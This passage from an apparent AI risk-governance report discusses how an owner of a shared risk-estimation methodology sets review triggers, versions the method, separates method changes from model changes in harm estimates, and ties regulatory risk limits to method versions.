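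The owner should define each trigger in advance, because otherwise people will argue about whether an event was serious enough. Numerical triggers involve a trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. In the water example, the method expects one successful attack a year. Suppose the owner reviews this assumption whenever there are four or more successes in a year. If the assumption is right, chance alone will trigger a review in about 2 percent of years. If the true rate has risen to three a year, a review will be triggered in only about 35 percent of years. Lowering the trigger to three successes would raise that chance of detection to 58 percent, but would also raise the false alarm rate to 8 percent.

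False alarms add up when there are many assumptions. If each of 50 independent assumptions has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the owner should expect about one false alarm a year. This seems tolerable if an alarm leads only to a quick review, but it would be a serious problem if each alarm automatically suspended releases.

For catastrophes, waiting for a count of incidents would mean updating the method too late. The owner has to watch for earlier evidence, such as controlled trials in which models help volunteers more than the method assumes. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping a record that links every assumption to its evidence, which would show which estimates are affected when a trial contradicts an assumption.

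The owner should update different parts of the method at different intervals, perhaps attack figures every quarter, scenarios once a year and after any trigger, and definitions only every two or three years. As with nuclear probabilistic risk assessments, only a change to the structure of the risk model would need a new full review.

### Comparing estimates across versions

Each revision makes new estimates harder to compare with old ones. In the water example, suppose version 1 of the method assumes that the staff and the monitoring software look for intruders independently, and an incident then shows that they do not. Correcting this in version 2 makes every estimate 1.5 times as high. Meanwhile, a developer replaces its AI model with one that makes break-ins 1.5 times as likely.

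| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Older AI model | $30 million | $45 million |
| Newer AI model | $45 million | $67.5 million |

If the developer published only one estimate for each AI model, the public would see a rise from $30 million to $67.5 million and might blame all of it on the new model. Running both versions on both models separates the two causes:

total change = change in the method × change in the AI model = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

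The estimates in the two rows may not rise by the same factor. Suppose version 1 used a benchmark on which both models scored 100 percent, and so gave both an estimate of $30 million. Version 2 would then show a difference between the models that version 1 could not measure, and no single factor could convert the old estimates into the new ones. The owner should publish all four numbers so readers can tell whether a single factor applies.

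To recalculate old estimates when the method changes, developers need to keep the test results behind each estimate as well as the final figure. They may also have to keep retired AI models usable, because a new version of the method could require new tests. Every estimate should carry the version numbers of the method, the scenario list and the data, much as climate modelers label their emissions files.

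When statisticians who track consumer prices replace the basket of goods, they link the old and new series through a period that both cover. An AI regulator could link versions of a shared methodology in the same way, but small errors would accumulate. If each link were typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 and the errors were independent, a chain of nine links would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.7. Quarterly updates would produce nine links in a little over two years. The owner should therefore occasionally rerun one retired reference model on the latest version, instead of relying on the whole chain.

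Developers should not be able to choose which version of the methodology they use, because they would choose the more lenient one. The owner could require each developer to use the version in force when it begins its final tests, and to use both the old and new versions for the first few months after a change.

A risk limit should also state which version of the method it was set under. Suppose a regulator set a limit of $50 million a year in harm under version 1. The older AI model passes under both versions, but the newer one passes under version 1 at $45 million and fails under version 2 at $67.5 million. The developer would probably ask the regulator to raise the limit to $75 million, because only the method had changed. That would be reasonable if the regulator had chosen $50 million only to rank systems. But if $50 million was the most harm the public should have to accept, the limit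 should stay where it is, because version 1 had been underestimating the harm.
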